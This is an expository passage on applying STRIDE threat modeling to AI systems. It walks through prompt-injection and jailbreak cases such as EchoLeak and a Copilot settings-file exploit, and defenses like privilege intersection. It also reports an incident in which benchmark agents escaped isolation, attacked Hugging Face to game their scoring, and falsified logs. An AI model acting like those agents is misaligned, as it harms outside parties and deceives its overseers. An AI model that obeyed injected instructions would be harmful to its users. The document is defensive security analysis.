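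This argument has some force because developers use refusals where they would once have used permissions. An ordinary program limits its users by leaving functions out or by checking each account. A model has the same abilities whoever is using it, and the developer relies on training to make it withhold some of them. If only a refusal keeps a user from a function, a user who gets past the refusal gains that function.

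Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection as a step before privilege escalation. They divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages, like those of a malware attack. Injection is the first stage, "initial access", and ends once the attacker's text is in the model's context. Jailbreaking is the second, "privilege escalation". The attacker may then look for useful data and tools, make the attack persist in the system's memory, control it remotely, spread it to other systems and carry out the theft or damage.

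Brodt and colleagues accept that attackers can skip stages, and that injection alone may be enough if the attacker asks for something the model would do anyway. This exception covers some of the most serious attacks. Forwarding a message is a normal task for an email assistant, so an attacker who gets it to forward private mail may not need a jailbreak. By their definition, that attack would involve no privilege escalation, even though a stranger receives the mail.

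*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) notes that researchers use "privilege escalation" for both alignment bypass, which gets a model to do what it would otherwise refuse, and capability abuse, which gets an agent to use its existing permissions for the attacker's benefit. An attack may involve either, both or neither. McHugh works for Preamble, a security company that reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, before the attack had that name.

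Alignment bypass techniques share a purpose but use different methods, so a defense against one may do nothing against another. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection techniques, divides the techniques that Brodt and colleagues label privilege escalation among several families, including overriding earlier instructions, disguising text and giving the model a persona.

### The case against

A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot keeps the same account and the same rights. She still cannot read anyone else's conversations or change anyone else's settings. The rule she gets around, such as a ban on instructions for making a weapon, normally applies to every customer, whereas an access rule depends on who is asking. Kohnfelder and Garg's reasoning about Windows 95 applies here, because a system with only one level of access has no higher level for an attacker to reach. The jailbreak also does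 not violate authorization as Mauri and Damiani define it.

A refusal is also much less dependable than a permission check. A file server that denies a user access to a folder will do so however she words the request, but a model that refuses a question may answer a differently worded version. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a guide from the security company NCC Group, warns that developers cannot rely on models to moderate themselves. A team that thinks of refusals as permission checks may trust them too much.

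Some refusals enforce differences in what users are allowed to do. Suppose a provider lets vetted biologists ask questions that its model refuses to answer for everyone else. An ordinary customer who jailbreaks the model then gets something that the provider reserves for other accounts, which is elevation of privilege. The same is true if a company tells its chatbot to reveal salaries only to managers and another employee gets it to reveal them. An analyst can ask whether the system would have granted the same request to somebody else. If so, the refusal is serving as an access control, and the developer should probably replace it with a real permission check.

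### Tampering with instructions

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses STRIDE to classify flaws in the software around agents that run on people's own computers. It classes untrusted text that enters a prompt or an agent's memory as tampering. It reserves elevation of privilege for failures of isolation, such as a missing sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach).

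They divide tampering in two because untrusted data can also do harm later, when the software turns the model's output into a file path or a command. Checking the text that goes into the prompt would not catch a dangerous path in the output. Their terms are not entirely consistent, since they list "privilege escalation", along with missing authentication, as an example of spoofing.

The argument for tampering is that the model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence. An attacker who adds a sentence changes that sequence, even if the developer's stored instructions stay intact. Mauri and Damiani's definition of integrity covers unauthorized additions as well as changes. Classifying the attack as tampering also directs attention to where an indirect injection begins, even when the agent saves the text and acts on it days later.

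The label fits direct injection less well. A user's message is supposed to influence the model, so typing an instruction is not by itself an unauthorized change.

The usual defenses against tampering also do not stop the attack. A digital signature on a hostile email would only confirm that the attacker sent it. Developers can protect against SQL injection with parameterized queries, which keep the database from treating a user's text as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether a developer or an attacker wrote it.

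Developers can mark outside text as data or train a model to give it less weight. David C expects these measures to make attacks harder but not end them. He is more skeptical of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect a complete fix.

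### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy introduced the term "confused deputy" in a 1988 article about a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory so it could record usage statistics. The same directory held a billing file. A user gave that file's name as the destination for some debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change the file, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

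David C recommends treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. An email assistant is authorized to read and send its owner's mail, and an attacker who injects instructions decides how it uses that access. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by making it use the requester's permissions instead of its own. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because he thinks nobody can remove the risk that it will follow the wrong party's instructions. Developers therefore have to limit what happens when it does.

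This account explains how an attacker gains privilege, so it is consistent with classifying the attack as elevation of privilege. Kohnfelder and Garg put a server that misused its permissions in that category in 1999. The two views seem to disagree because they consider different parties' privileges. The attack leaves the assistant's permissions unchanged but lets the attacker use permissions that belonged only to the owner. STRIDE focuses on what an attacker gains, so the attack counts as elevation of privilege.

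The confused deputy problem does little to explain ordinary jailbreaks. A chatbot with no tools or private data has no authority that the user lacks, so it has none to misuse when it writes an insulting poem.

In a 2026 proposal, Mujeeb separates prompt injection, which corrupts an agent's instructions, from permission escalation, which corrupts the legitimate use of its authority. Mujeeb's "Syntactic-Semantic Privilege Escalation Model" applies this distinction to single agents, to agents that direct other agents, and to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Mujeeb also identifies a gap in research on what happens when one agent inherits another's permissions, and recommends enforcing limits outside the agent's own reasoning.

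Separating the two problems is useful because either can occur without the other. Injected text might only make a summary inaccurate, and an agent with too much access might expose a private file in response to an ordinary request. The term "permission escalation" is slightly misleading, though, because the agent's permissions need not increase. Its meaning is close to McHugh's "capability abuse", whereas Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" for the jailbreak. A reader who finds either term in a threat model should check which meaning the analyst intended.

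### Four cases

Comparing what each person could do before and after an attack resolves most of these disputes.

| Case | Before | After | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user obtains forbidden text | The user can send prompts and read answers, but the model refuses this text to everyone | The user has the text and the same access rights | None of the six, unless other accounts may have the text |
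| A user obtains hidden instructions | The user can talk to the model but cannot read the developer's instructions | The user can read them | Information disclosure |
| An email makes an assistant forward its owner's mail | The sender can write to the owner but cannot read the owner's mail; the assistant can read and send it | The sender can read the forwarded mail; the assistant's permissions are unchanged | Elevation of privilege through a confused deputy, leading to information disclosure |
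| A chat user triggers a tool that runs with administrator rights | The user can chat; the tool can change other people's accounts | The user can change those accounts through the tool | Elevation of privilege |

The forbidden text in the first case may still do serious harm, but that harm comes from what the text says and how someone uses it. If the text were a patient's record from the training data, the attack would be information disclosure, however the user got it.

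Revealing a chatbot's hidden instructions is harmless if they only set its tone, but it can be a step toward elevation of privilege in other cases. nccdavid gives the example of a developer who writes a secret key into the instructions and tells the model not to reveal it. Anyone who extracts the key may be able to use the service it protects.

Hiding the model's answers may not protect a key placed in its instructions. nccdavid describes an application that shows users only whether a model finds their joke funny. If an attacker can make that verdict depend on a letter in the hidden instructions, each verdict halves the remaining possibilities, and five are enough to identify one of 26 letters. The developer should leave the key out of the instructions.

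In the administrator case, if the tool carries out any request that the model passes on, the user may only have to ask, and the flaw is a missing access check. If the developer has told the model to run the tool only for managers, the user may need a jailbreak, which becomes the means of elevation. In both cases, the tool itself should check whether the user has the right to make the change.

Tenable, a security company, demonstrated a similar weakness in December 2025 with a travel-booking agent built on Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent at first would not say which actions it could perform, but it gave a full list when the testers reworded the request. They could then reach other customers' bookings. nccdavid had described the general problem in 2024, using the example of a model that can read several people's financial records when each user may see only their own. nccdavid advises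 treating the model as a possible attacker and denying it any access an attacker should not have.

A direct injection elevates privilege only if the application lets the model do something the user isn't allowed to do. In an indirect injection, the attacker often has no rights in the victim's system, so almost any use of the victim's tools elevates their privilege.

An indirect injection can also belong in another category. David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV so that a model will recommend an interview. This is best described as tampering, because the applicant has corrupted an assessment that the recruiter relies on. Microsoft (2025) similarly describes indirect injection as a technique with several possible consequences, including theft of a user's data, which is among the most widely demonstrated.

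Grouping different attacks under "alignment bypass" makes test results hard to interpret. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz counted an attack on their chatbot as successful if the model strayed from its assigned task, revealed its hidden instructions or produced prohibited content. A single success rate therefore combines attacks that harm different parties and require different responses from developers.

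### How vendors label real vulnerabilities

When a vendor confirms a security flaw, the flaw usually receives a number in CVE, a public catalog of vulnerabilities. The entry's title often names a consequence, such as information disclosure, and a separate field gives the underlying weakness.

The best-known example of the email case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in which a hostile email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out private data without the user clicking on anything. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how the attack evaded a filter for injected prompts and a control that removed links, then sent the data out through an approved Microsoft domain. Aim Labs, which analyzed the flaw, called it an "LLM Scope Violation". McHugh classifies it mainly as capability abuse because Copilot already had access to the data.

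Microsoft titles CVE-2025-32711 "Information Disclosure", according to the record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. The description gives the cause as "Ai command injection". An earlier copy of the record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the weakness as command injection, but Microsoft now uses the broader label "injection". The GCVE record contains no report of criminal use.

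Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Part of the difference comes from a field called "scope", which records whether a flaw in one component affects resources under a different security authority. Microsoft judged that it did, and NIST disagreed. Under the standard formula, changing this field alone would have raised NIST's score to 8.6. The rest of the difference comes from Microsoft's view that the attack also did some harm to integrity. The disagreement over scope is much the same as a disagreement over whether the attack elevated privilege.

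EchoLeak needed only the access Copilot already had, but CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, let the assistant remove a limit on itself. Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* explains that injected text could make the assistant change a project's settings file, bypass security controls and run the attacker's commands. The attack began with injection, continued with tampering and ended with elevation of privilege. The official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), names only the final result in its title and gives a score of 7.8.

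Later flaws in Copilot's coding tools have received various labels since 2025. In a single month, SANS Internet Storm Center's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday* (2026) listed Copilot vulnerabilities under remote code execution, elevation of privilege and security feature bypass.

| Vulnerability | Consequence in the title | Weakness | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 (EchoLeak), June 2025 | Information disclosure | Injection | 9.3 from Microsoft; 7.5 from NIST |
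| CVE-2025-53773, August 2025 | Remote code execution | Command injection | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-21257, February 2026 | Elevation of privilege | Command injection | 8.0 |
| CVE-2026-70335, August 2026 | Elevation of privilege | Operating-system command injection | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-81380, September 2026 | Information disclosure | Command injection | 5.3 |

The weakness label for the February flaw comes from GCVE (2026). The last two rows come from Lutra Security's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) and *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Neither record specifies whether the attacker would use a prompt, so these flaws show how Microsoft labels command injection in an AI product, but not necessarily how it labels prompt injection. The two flaws that scored 7.8 have the same rating for every factor in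 the formula, although one is titled as remote code execution and the other as elevation of privilege.

Some findings never get a CVE number because the vendor doesn't accept them as vulnerabilities. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that the vendor did not consider the problem a security issue and expected an existing feature, Workspace Trust, to handle it. TecnetOne describes a dispute in which Microsoft rejected a researcher's reports about Copilot because the effects were limited to the user's own session and involved neither unauthorized data access nor privilege escalation. The researcher considered any manipulation beyond the AI's intended limits a security concern. Microsoft's position matches the forbidden-text row in the table of cases, but whether it was right depends on what the reports showed.

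### Choosing controls

The right controls depend on which permission, if any, the attacker has gained. If a user only wants forbidden text, the provider can reduce how much the model produces with safety training, output filters and suspensions for repeat offenders, but removing the model's tools would make no difference.

Filters are useful in the email case but cannot be the only control. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz classed an email attack as alignment bypass, then stripped markup from retrieved documents and marked the emails as outside content. Indirect injections still succeeded in 10% of their tests. Neither measure would limit the damage from a successful attack, because neither changes what the assistant can do.

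David C endorses a simple rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The rule can be written as:

*allowed actions = actions the owner may take ∩ actions the sender may take*

The symbol ∩ means that an action must be in both groups. A mailbox's owner may read every message in it and send mail to anyone, while a stranger may only write to the owner. After reading the stranger's email, the assistant could therefore tell the owner its contents but could not open other messages or write to a third party, so the forwarding attack would fail even if the model obeyed the hidden instruction.

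The rule would also block legitimate work, such as an assistant reading a supplier's invoice, looking up the matching order and paying it. A developer might allow such actions only after the owner has approved the exact recipient and amount. Software outside the model should enforce that approval, since an attacker may be able to persuade the model not to ask for it. David C also recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for the job if the business can't tolerate the remaining risk.

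Limiting an agent's permissions also protects against attacks that involve no injected instruction. In August 2026, Willison (2026) discussed an exploit against a coding agent and later accepted a reader's objection that it was not a classic prompt injection. The model had not followed any malicious instruction from the website involved. The attack exploited the agent's working environment, so Willison called it "more of a confused environment attack". A prompt filter would have found no malicious instruction to block. Willison agreed with the researcher Johann Rehberger that unattended coding agents should run in a sandbox, with restricted network access and without the user's passwords or keys.

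### Severity and rewards

Companies also use these distinctions to decide how urgently to fix a flaw and how much to pay the person who reports it. Microsoft classes prompt injection as a form of "inference manipulation" and rates it by its effect on other people, so it treats an injection that only changes the model's words as a content issue.

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a bug bounty for AI safety problems alongside its existing security bounty. It sends reports of access beyond a user's authorized permissions to the security program. Under their rules, the two companies would probably handle the four cases as follows.

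| Case | Microsoft's Copilot bounty | OpenAI's bounties |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden text | Usually no award | Outside the public safety program; occasional private programs for certain harms |
| Hidden instructions | Usually no award | Safety program, if they expose OpenAI's proprietary information |
| Email that makes an assistant forward mail | Up to $8,000 as inference manipulation or $12,000 as information disclosure | Safety program, if the attack is reliable enough |
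| Chat user who triggers an administrator's tool | Up to $20,000 as improper access control | Security program |

Microsoft pays the highest award a report qualifies for, so a researcher who found the email flaw would benefit from demonstrating the mail theft as well as the injection. A report showing only that the assistant had followed a stranger's instructions might earn nothing.

OpenAI requires a reported third-party injection to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, but reliability is a poor measure of danger when an attacker can try many targets with little effort. An email attack that worked one time in ten would miss the threshold, but an attacker who got it in front of 1,000 people's assistants could expect to hijack about 100.

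## Which machine learning failures fit none of the six categories?

Many machine learning failures, such as a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text, fit none of the six STRIDE categories. A STRIDE threat normally involves an adversary, a security property they violate, and a boundary they cross without permission. Machine learning systems can do harm when one or more of these is missing. For example, a customer may misuse a model without exceeding their access, or a model may make a dangerous mistake that nobody provoked.

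Hernan and colleagues explain that security analysts concentrate on adversaries because an attacker can create the exact conditions that trigger a flaw, even one that developers might dismiss because it appears by chance once in a billion uses. Hernan and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be an insider who has permission to use a database for their job. If the insider falsifies records, it is still tampering, because integrity means that only appropriate people change data, and only in appropriate ways.

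### Attacks that break no access rule

Siva Kumar and colleagues recorded whether each of the 11 attacks in their 2019 taxonomy violates traditional technological notions of access or authorization. They answered "no" for seven: perturbation, poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, model stealing, reprogramming and adversarial examples in the physical world. They gave much the same reason each time, that the attacker needs no special privileges and sends data just as a legitimate user would. For instance, an attacker needed only a Twitter account to corrupt Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

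On the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack disputed the entry for perturbation. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' example, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray so that a model classifies a normal scan as abnormal. Shostack sketched the system as he imagined it, with the clinic's scans kept in a data store. Even if somebody altered a copy of a scan on Instagram, putting that copy back into the clinic's store would require write permission. He therefore considered the attack tampering, which is a traditional kind of misuse. He suggested that Siva Kumar and colleagues either draw the system and show where the attacker is, or define "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely.

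Shostack is right about the X-ray, but his objection applies only to the items on the list that require an attacker to change something inside a system that they have no right to change.

| Attack marked "no" | Does Shostack's objection apply? | Closest STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Yes, if the attacker alters someone else's stored input; no, if users submit their own files | Depends on what the wrong answer allows |
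| Poisoning | Yes, if the attacker must write to a private dataset; no, if the developer collects data from the public | Usually tampering |
| Physical adversarial example | Rarely, since anyone can wear patterned glasses | Depends on what the wrong answer allows |
| Model inversion and membership inference | No, because the attacker only sends queries | Information disclosure |
| Model stealing | No, because the attacker only sends queries | Information disclosure, though distillation is a doubtful case |
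| Reprogramming | No, because the attacker only sends queries | None |

One of the poisoning examples shows why Shostack wanted a diagram. Researchers added malicious samples to a medical dataset until the samples made up 8% of it, which changed a model's recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by about 75% for half of the patients. Whether an attacker would need unauthorized access to do this depends on how a hospital collects its records, which Siva Kumar and colleagues' table does not cover.

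An attack marked "no" in the access column can therefore still fall within STRIDE, as extraction through ordinary accounts does. The "no" is more useful as a warning that a login check will not stop the attacker.

### Misuse by permitted users

Reprogramming, the one attack in the table with no STRIDE category, means making a model do a job its owner did not intend. In the experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers made an image classifier count squares. They placed a small picture of squares inside a specially computed pattern of noise, then read the classifier's usual labels as numbers, so that "goldfish", for example, meant two. They imagined an attacker using a cloud photo service this way to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs, and then opening accounts to send spam.

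It is hard to say which security property of the photo service this would violate. The model's weights stay the same, the attacker learns no secrets, and other customers may notice nothing. Siva Kumar and colleagues list integrity and availability, but they define integrity as an assurance that only authorized parties can modify the system, and the attacker modifies only a query. nccdavid identifies the model's computing power as the target. Using enough of it to slow the service would be denial of service, while using less is closer to a breach of the terms of use.

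Marshall and colleagues call reprogramming an abuse scenario and expect a company to disable the offender's account rather than open a security incident. Their example involves weak access controls on a face recognition service. STRIDE covers that ordinary authorization flaw, but not a business partner who uses valid access to make deepfakes. Marshall and colleagues call this use authenticated but "inappropriate" and acknowledge a gray area.

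The harm from misuse often falls on people outside the system. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* distinguishes threats to a machine learning system, such as model theft, from threats from it, such as a phishing email written at a user's request. The provider's diagram shows a customer sending a permitted request and receiving an answer. The email counts as spoofing only on the diagram of the company that receives it. A provider that looks only for threats to its own system could therefore miss this misuse.

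### Failures without an attacker

Siva Kumar and colleagues also list six unintentional failures, in which a system produces a result that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The system earns its reward in a way the designer did not intend | A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess covers its camera |
| Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | A robot moving a box knocks over a vase in its path |
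| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | A program that has learned to avoid lava in a simulation fails when researchers move the lava slightly |
| Natural adversarial examples | The model gets an unaltered input wrong | Researchers find such inputs by searching for the model's mistakes |
| Common corruption | Everyday disturbances reduce accuracy | Fog, noise or a change in brightness makes a picture harder to classify |
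| Incomplete testing | Developers do not test realistic conditions | A team prepares for doctored stop signs but not for one that the wind has knocked down |

Siva Kumar and colleagues name a security property for each attack, but for all six unintentional failures they write "safety of the system" instead, and safety is not a STRIDE property.

An accident and an attack can have the same result. A self-driving car may miss a stop sign because of fog or because somebody shines a colored light on it. A STRIDE analysis might find the light because it is an attack, but the fog is not one. Testing for attacks means looking for the worst input that someone could create, while testing for fog means finding out how often fog occurs and how often the model then fails. Small error rates matter even without an attacker. If each car in a fleet of 10,000 passes 50 signs a day and misreads one sign in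 10,000, the fleet will make about 50 mistakes a day.

Rate limits and spare capacity, which defend against denial of service, would not help the car recognize the sign in fog. An analyst could still try to include fog under denial of service, because Hernan and colleagues expect an available system to perform acceptably.

### Bias, confident errors and overreliance

A model can be biased even if all its training data is accurate. Suppose a company's managers hired 30% of the men who applied and 15% of the equally qualified women. A model trained on these records may learn to prefer men. Nobody tampered with the records, any signatures on them would be valid, and the model might score well when tested on other decisions by the same managers. If a competitor had planted false records to get the same result, that would be poisoning.

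Shostack noticed that Microsoft's 2019 documents included little about bias. He thought distributional shift might cover it, but considered that a poor prompt because bias can come from data that represents the real world correctly. In *PHANTOM-B*, a list of prompts for finding threats in software that calls a language model, Shostack (2026) adds that people may disagree about whether an answer is biased. If a model always depicts a board of directors as white men, someone may argue that boards commonly look like that. Whether that output is biased depends on the baseline, whereas a permission check enforces a definite rule.

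Language models also state falsehoods confidently, for example by citing a paper that does not exist. Such a citation does little harm if the reader looks it up. Microsoft therefore tells teams to consider overreliance, which occurs when people accept wrong output, typically because the system's design makes errors hard to spot. It also warns that users may overestimate a model's abilities or use its output for unintended purposes. Shostack saw an example of overreliance while teaching threat modeling. A student thought a diagram made by a language model was "pretty good", although it had no trust boundaries and the class had discussed their importance.

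STRIDE's element table does not help much with overreliance. The person who reads a model's answer is an external entity, for which the table lists only spoofing and repudiation. An analyst who followed the table would ask whether someone could impersonate the reader or whether the reader could deny an action, but not whether the reader would believe a false answer.

### When a company's own agents attack

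In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Some of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

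Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Because there were about 1,300 long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze them, and they warn that the agents doing this analysis were often unreliable.

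STRIDE's categories cover most of what happened. Getting past the isolation and into another company's systems is elevation of privilege, and trying to interfere with the scoring program is tampering. The agents also looked for ways to alter or delete records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. Falsifying a log is tampering and also makes repudiation easier.

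But an analyst using STRIDE would probably not have expected these threats to come from the agents. As with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic reported in October, the developer's own system did something the developer had not intended. On a diagram, OpenAI's agents would normally be processes inside the company's trust boundary. The element table lists all six threats for a process, but analysts usually read them as things an attacker might do to it. Kohnfelder and Garg left rogue administrators outside the six categories in 1999, and an agent that uses its access for unapproved purposes resembles one.

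Hernan and colleagues recommended examining data flows that stay inside a trust boundary, but spending more effort on those that come from outside. This was a compromise between an imagined theorist, who would ignore internal flows, and an imagined practitioner, who would reply that anything can fail. The advice is sensible for a sales database, but for agents that can run code, it could lead a team to neglect the most dangerous part of the system.

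To follow nccdavid's advice to treat a language model as a possible attacker, an analyst can draw the agent as an external entity with a boundary around it. Everything the agent sends to a shared server, a scoring program or a log then crosses a boundary, and the team has to consider what the agent could do there. Some teams may find it strange to distrust a system they built. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* explains that Shostack now says "boundary" instead of "trust boundary" because some learners got stuck on what "trust" meant. The shorter term also suits agents, since a team can draw the boundary before agreeing on how far to trust the model.

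Shostack + Friends Blog's *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* objects to describing agents as attackers with motives, because attributing human motives to a model gets in the way of analyzing what it did. Some people had described an agent's notes as messages to future versions of itself, but the notes could equally have been reminders to make up for the model's limited working memory. The post blames overreliance on benchmarks and cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

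*The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026) compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher did not want. *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) gives an example of the unstated limits on a request. A friend who gets you coffee will not snatch a cup from a stranger, although you never ruled that out.

On any of these accounts, the incident was reward hacking, because the agents pursued a score by means that OpenAI had not intended. It would count as an unintentional failure in Siva Kumar and colleagues' taxonomy, but for Hugging Face it was an attack like any other. A security team does not need to determine the motive, because it would restrict the agents' network access and protect the logs either way.

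### Harm from a team of agents

A group of agents can also do harm when none of them breaks a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In one experiment, they asked the agents to write a program that would decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

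The test data contained 100 patients, of whom 28 had sepsis. To reach 95%, the program had to treat at least 27 people, so the lowest possible average cost was:

*(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445*

The agents could not meet both goals, so they had to balance safety against cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, programs written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by single agents, or about 16 or 17 of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. A gap measured on one task therefore cannot be assumed to be similar on another.

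Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part of the program, and teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice harm to patients or try to fix it. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Adjusting for whether anyone took these steps reduced the difference to 4 points. The evidence for this explanation was weaker on the recommender task.

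Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the standard.

Applying STRIDE to each member of the team would not reveal this problem, because no coder exceeded its permissions or sabotaged the others' work. Hernan and colleagues warned that secure components may be insecure when combined, but they were thinking of attacks. Fixing this problem depends more on assigning responsibility than on controlling access.

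### Is the gap a defect?

It may be unfair to criticize STRIDE for missing accidents. O'Reilly's *STRIDE*, a chapter from Shostack's book on threat modeling, says the method was meant to help developers identify "the types of attacks that software tends to experience". Teams can use other methods for other failures. Mauri and Damiani use failure mode and effects analysis to find both accidents and attacks, and Microsoft's 2026 guidance covers accidental misuse. Shostack's PHANTOM-B includes hallucination, overreliance and bias. He recommends using it for the parts of a system that use a language model and STRIDE for the whole system.

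This defense works only if the team uses another method. The bug bar by Marshall and colleagues covers only malicious failures, so a company that followed it would need a separate process for a biased hiring model. If the security staff left bias to the data scientists, and the data scientists tested only accuracy, nobody would look for bias. Shostack acknowledged in 2020 that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere, but thought a little redundancy could help.

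The defense is also weaker for agents that attack other systems. The agents at OpenAI broke into a company and falsified records, among other things that STRIDE is supposed to help analysts anticipate. A security team could not reasonably leave such attacks to a method for accidents just because no person ordered them.

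## Should STRIDE gain a seventh category or be replaced?

Security teams have tried four ways of closing the gaps in STRIDE. Some keep the six categories and list machine learning attacks under them. ASTRIDE, a proposal from December 2025, adds a seventh category for attacks on AI agents. Others use STRIDE alongside a separate catalog of attacks, or turn to a newer framework such as MAESTRO. The case for a seventh category is weak, because it largely duplicates the other six and ASTRIDE did not test whether it finds anything they miss. There is better evidence that analysts need a written reminder of attacks such as prompt injection, which they can have without changing STRIDE.

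### Attacks as subtypes

Shostack was trying this approach in his teaching in 2020, though he asked whether a new model would be better. Subtypes require fewer changes, because a team keeps its diagrams, element table and existing training. The existing categories can also be extended fairly easily. For example, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz count poisoned training data as tampering.

STRIDE's six categories cover some AI systems with little change. *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a guide from the security consultancy Bishop Fox, describes an AI travel agent that only looks up approved vendors and employees' profiles in an internal database. The agent could expose a profile or overload the database, but ordinary software in its place would pose nearly the same threats.

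The drawback is that a broad heading does not remind analysts of an attack they have never heard of. Someone has to list the subtypes, and the analysis may miss whatever that person left out. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, saw this happen when they applied three methods to one company's software, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports.

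The first method lists threats to AI assets under STRIDE's headings. It includes model poisoning, inversion, evasion and extraction, but it has no entry for prompt injection and missed that threat, even though the software reads email from outside the company. The second method has an entry for prompt injection, and the third, ThreatFinderAI, imports attacks from outside catalogs. Both identified prompt injection in all four processes examined. The missing entry is the simplest explanation for the first method's result, although the methods differ in other ways and were compared on only one system.

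### A letter for agents

A separate letter would make such attacks harder to overlook. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds "A" for "AI Agent-Specific Attacks". It defines the category mainly by examples: prompt injection, unsafe use of tools, reasoning subversion (steering the steps an agent takes to reach a decision) and context poisoning (planting false material in an agent's memory or working text).

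Most of the work concerns automation. Several models that can read images each analyze a system diagram and list possible threats. OpenAI's language model gpt-oss then combines these into one list.

Bandara and colleagues used about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams, each labeled with threats and defenses, to train the image-reading models, and set aside about 200 of them for testing. Training took 27 minutes. The models' errors fell during training, but errors on validation diagrams were up to three times as large as on the training diagrams. They take this as a sign of overfitting, which means learning details of the training examples that do not apply elsewhere.

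Before training, one of the models found only prompt injection; afterward, it also found context poisoning and unsafe tool use. Another found only reasoning subversion before training, then also found prompt injection and context poisoning.

Bandara and colleagues conclude that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy, but they give no accuracy figures, such as the share of threats in the test diagrams that the models found or the number of false alarms. They also do not compare seven categories with six. The training labels included agent-specific threats, so the models unsurprisingly learned to report them. The models might have learned just as well if the labels had put prompt injection under elevation of privilege.

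A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same diagrams and threats, one with six categories and one with seven, then count how many threats on an expert's list each copy found. Outsiders would have trouble running this test. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues considered ASTRIDE for their own comparison in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) but found no public materials that would let them reproduce its analysis.

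### Does the seventh letter match the other six?

STRIDE's original six categories classify attacks by the property they violate, while "agent-specific" classifies them by the kind of system under attack. An attack on an agent usually violates one of those properties too, so it belongs in both an original category and the new one.

| ASTRIDE's example | A possible case | Original category |
|---|---|---|
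| Prompt injection | A stranger's email makes an assistant forward private mail | Elevation of privilege, leading to information disclosure |
| Context poisoning | An intruder edits an agent's stored memory | Tampering |
| Unsafe tool use | A chat user gets an agent to change another customer's account | Elevation of privilege |
| Reasoning subversion | Hidden text makes an agent recommend the wrong supplier | Tampering |

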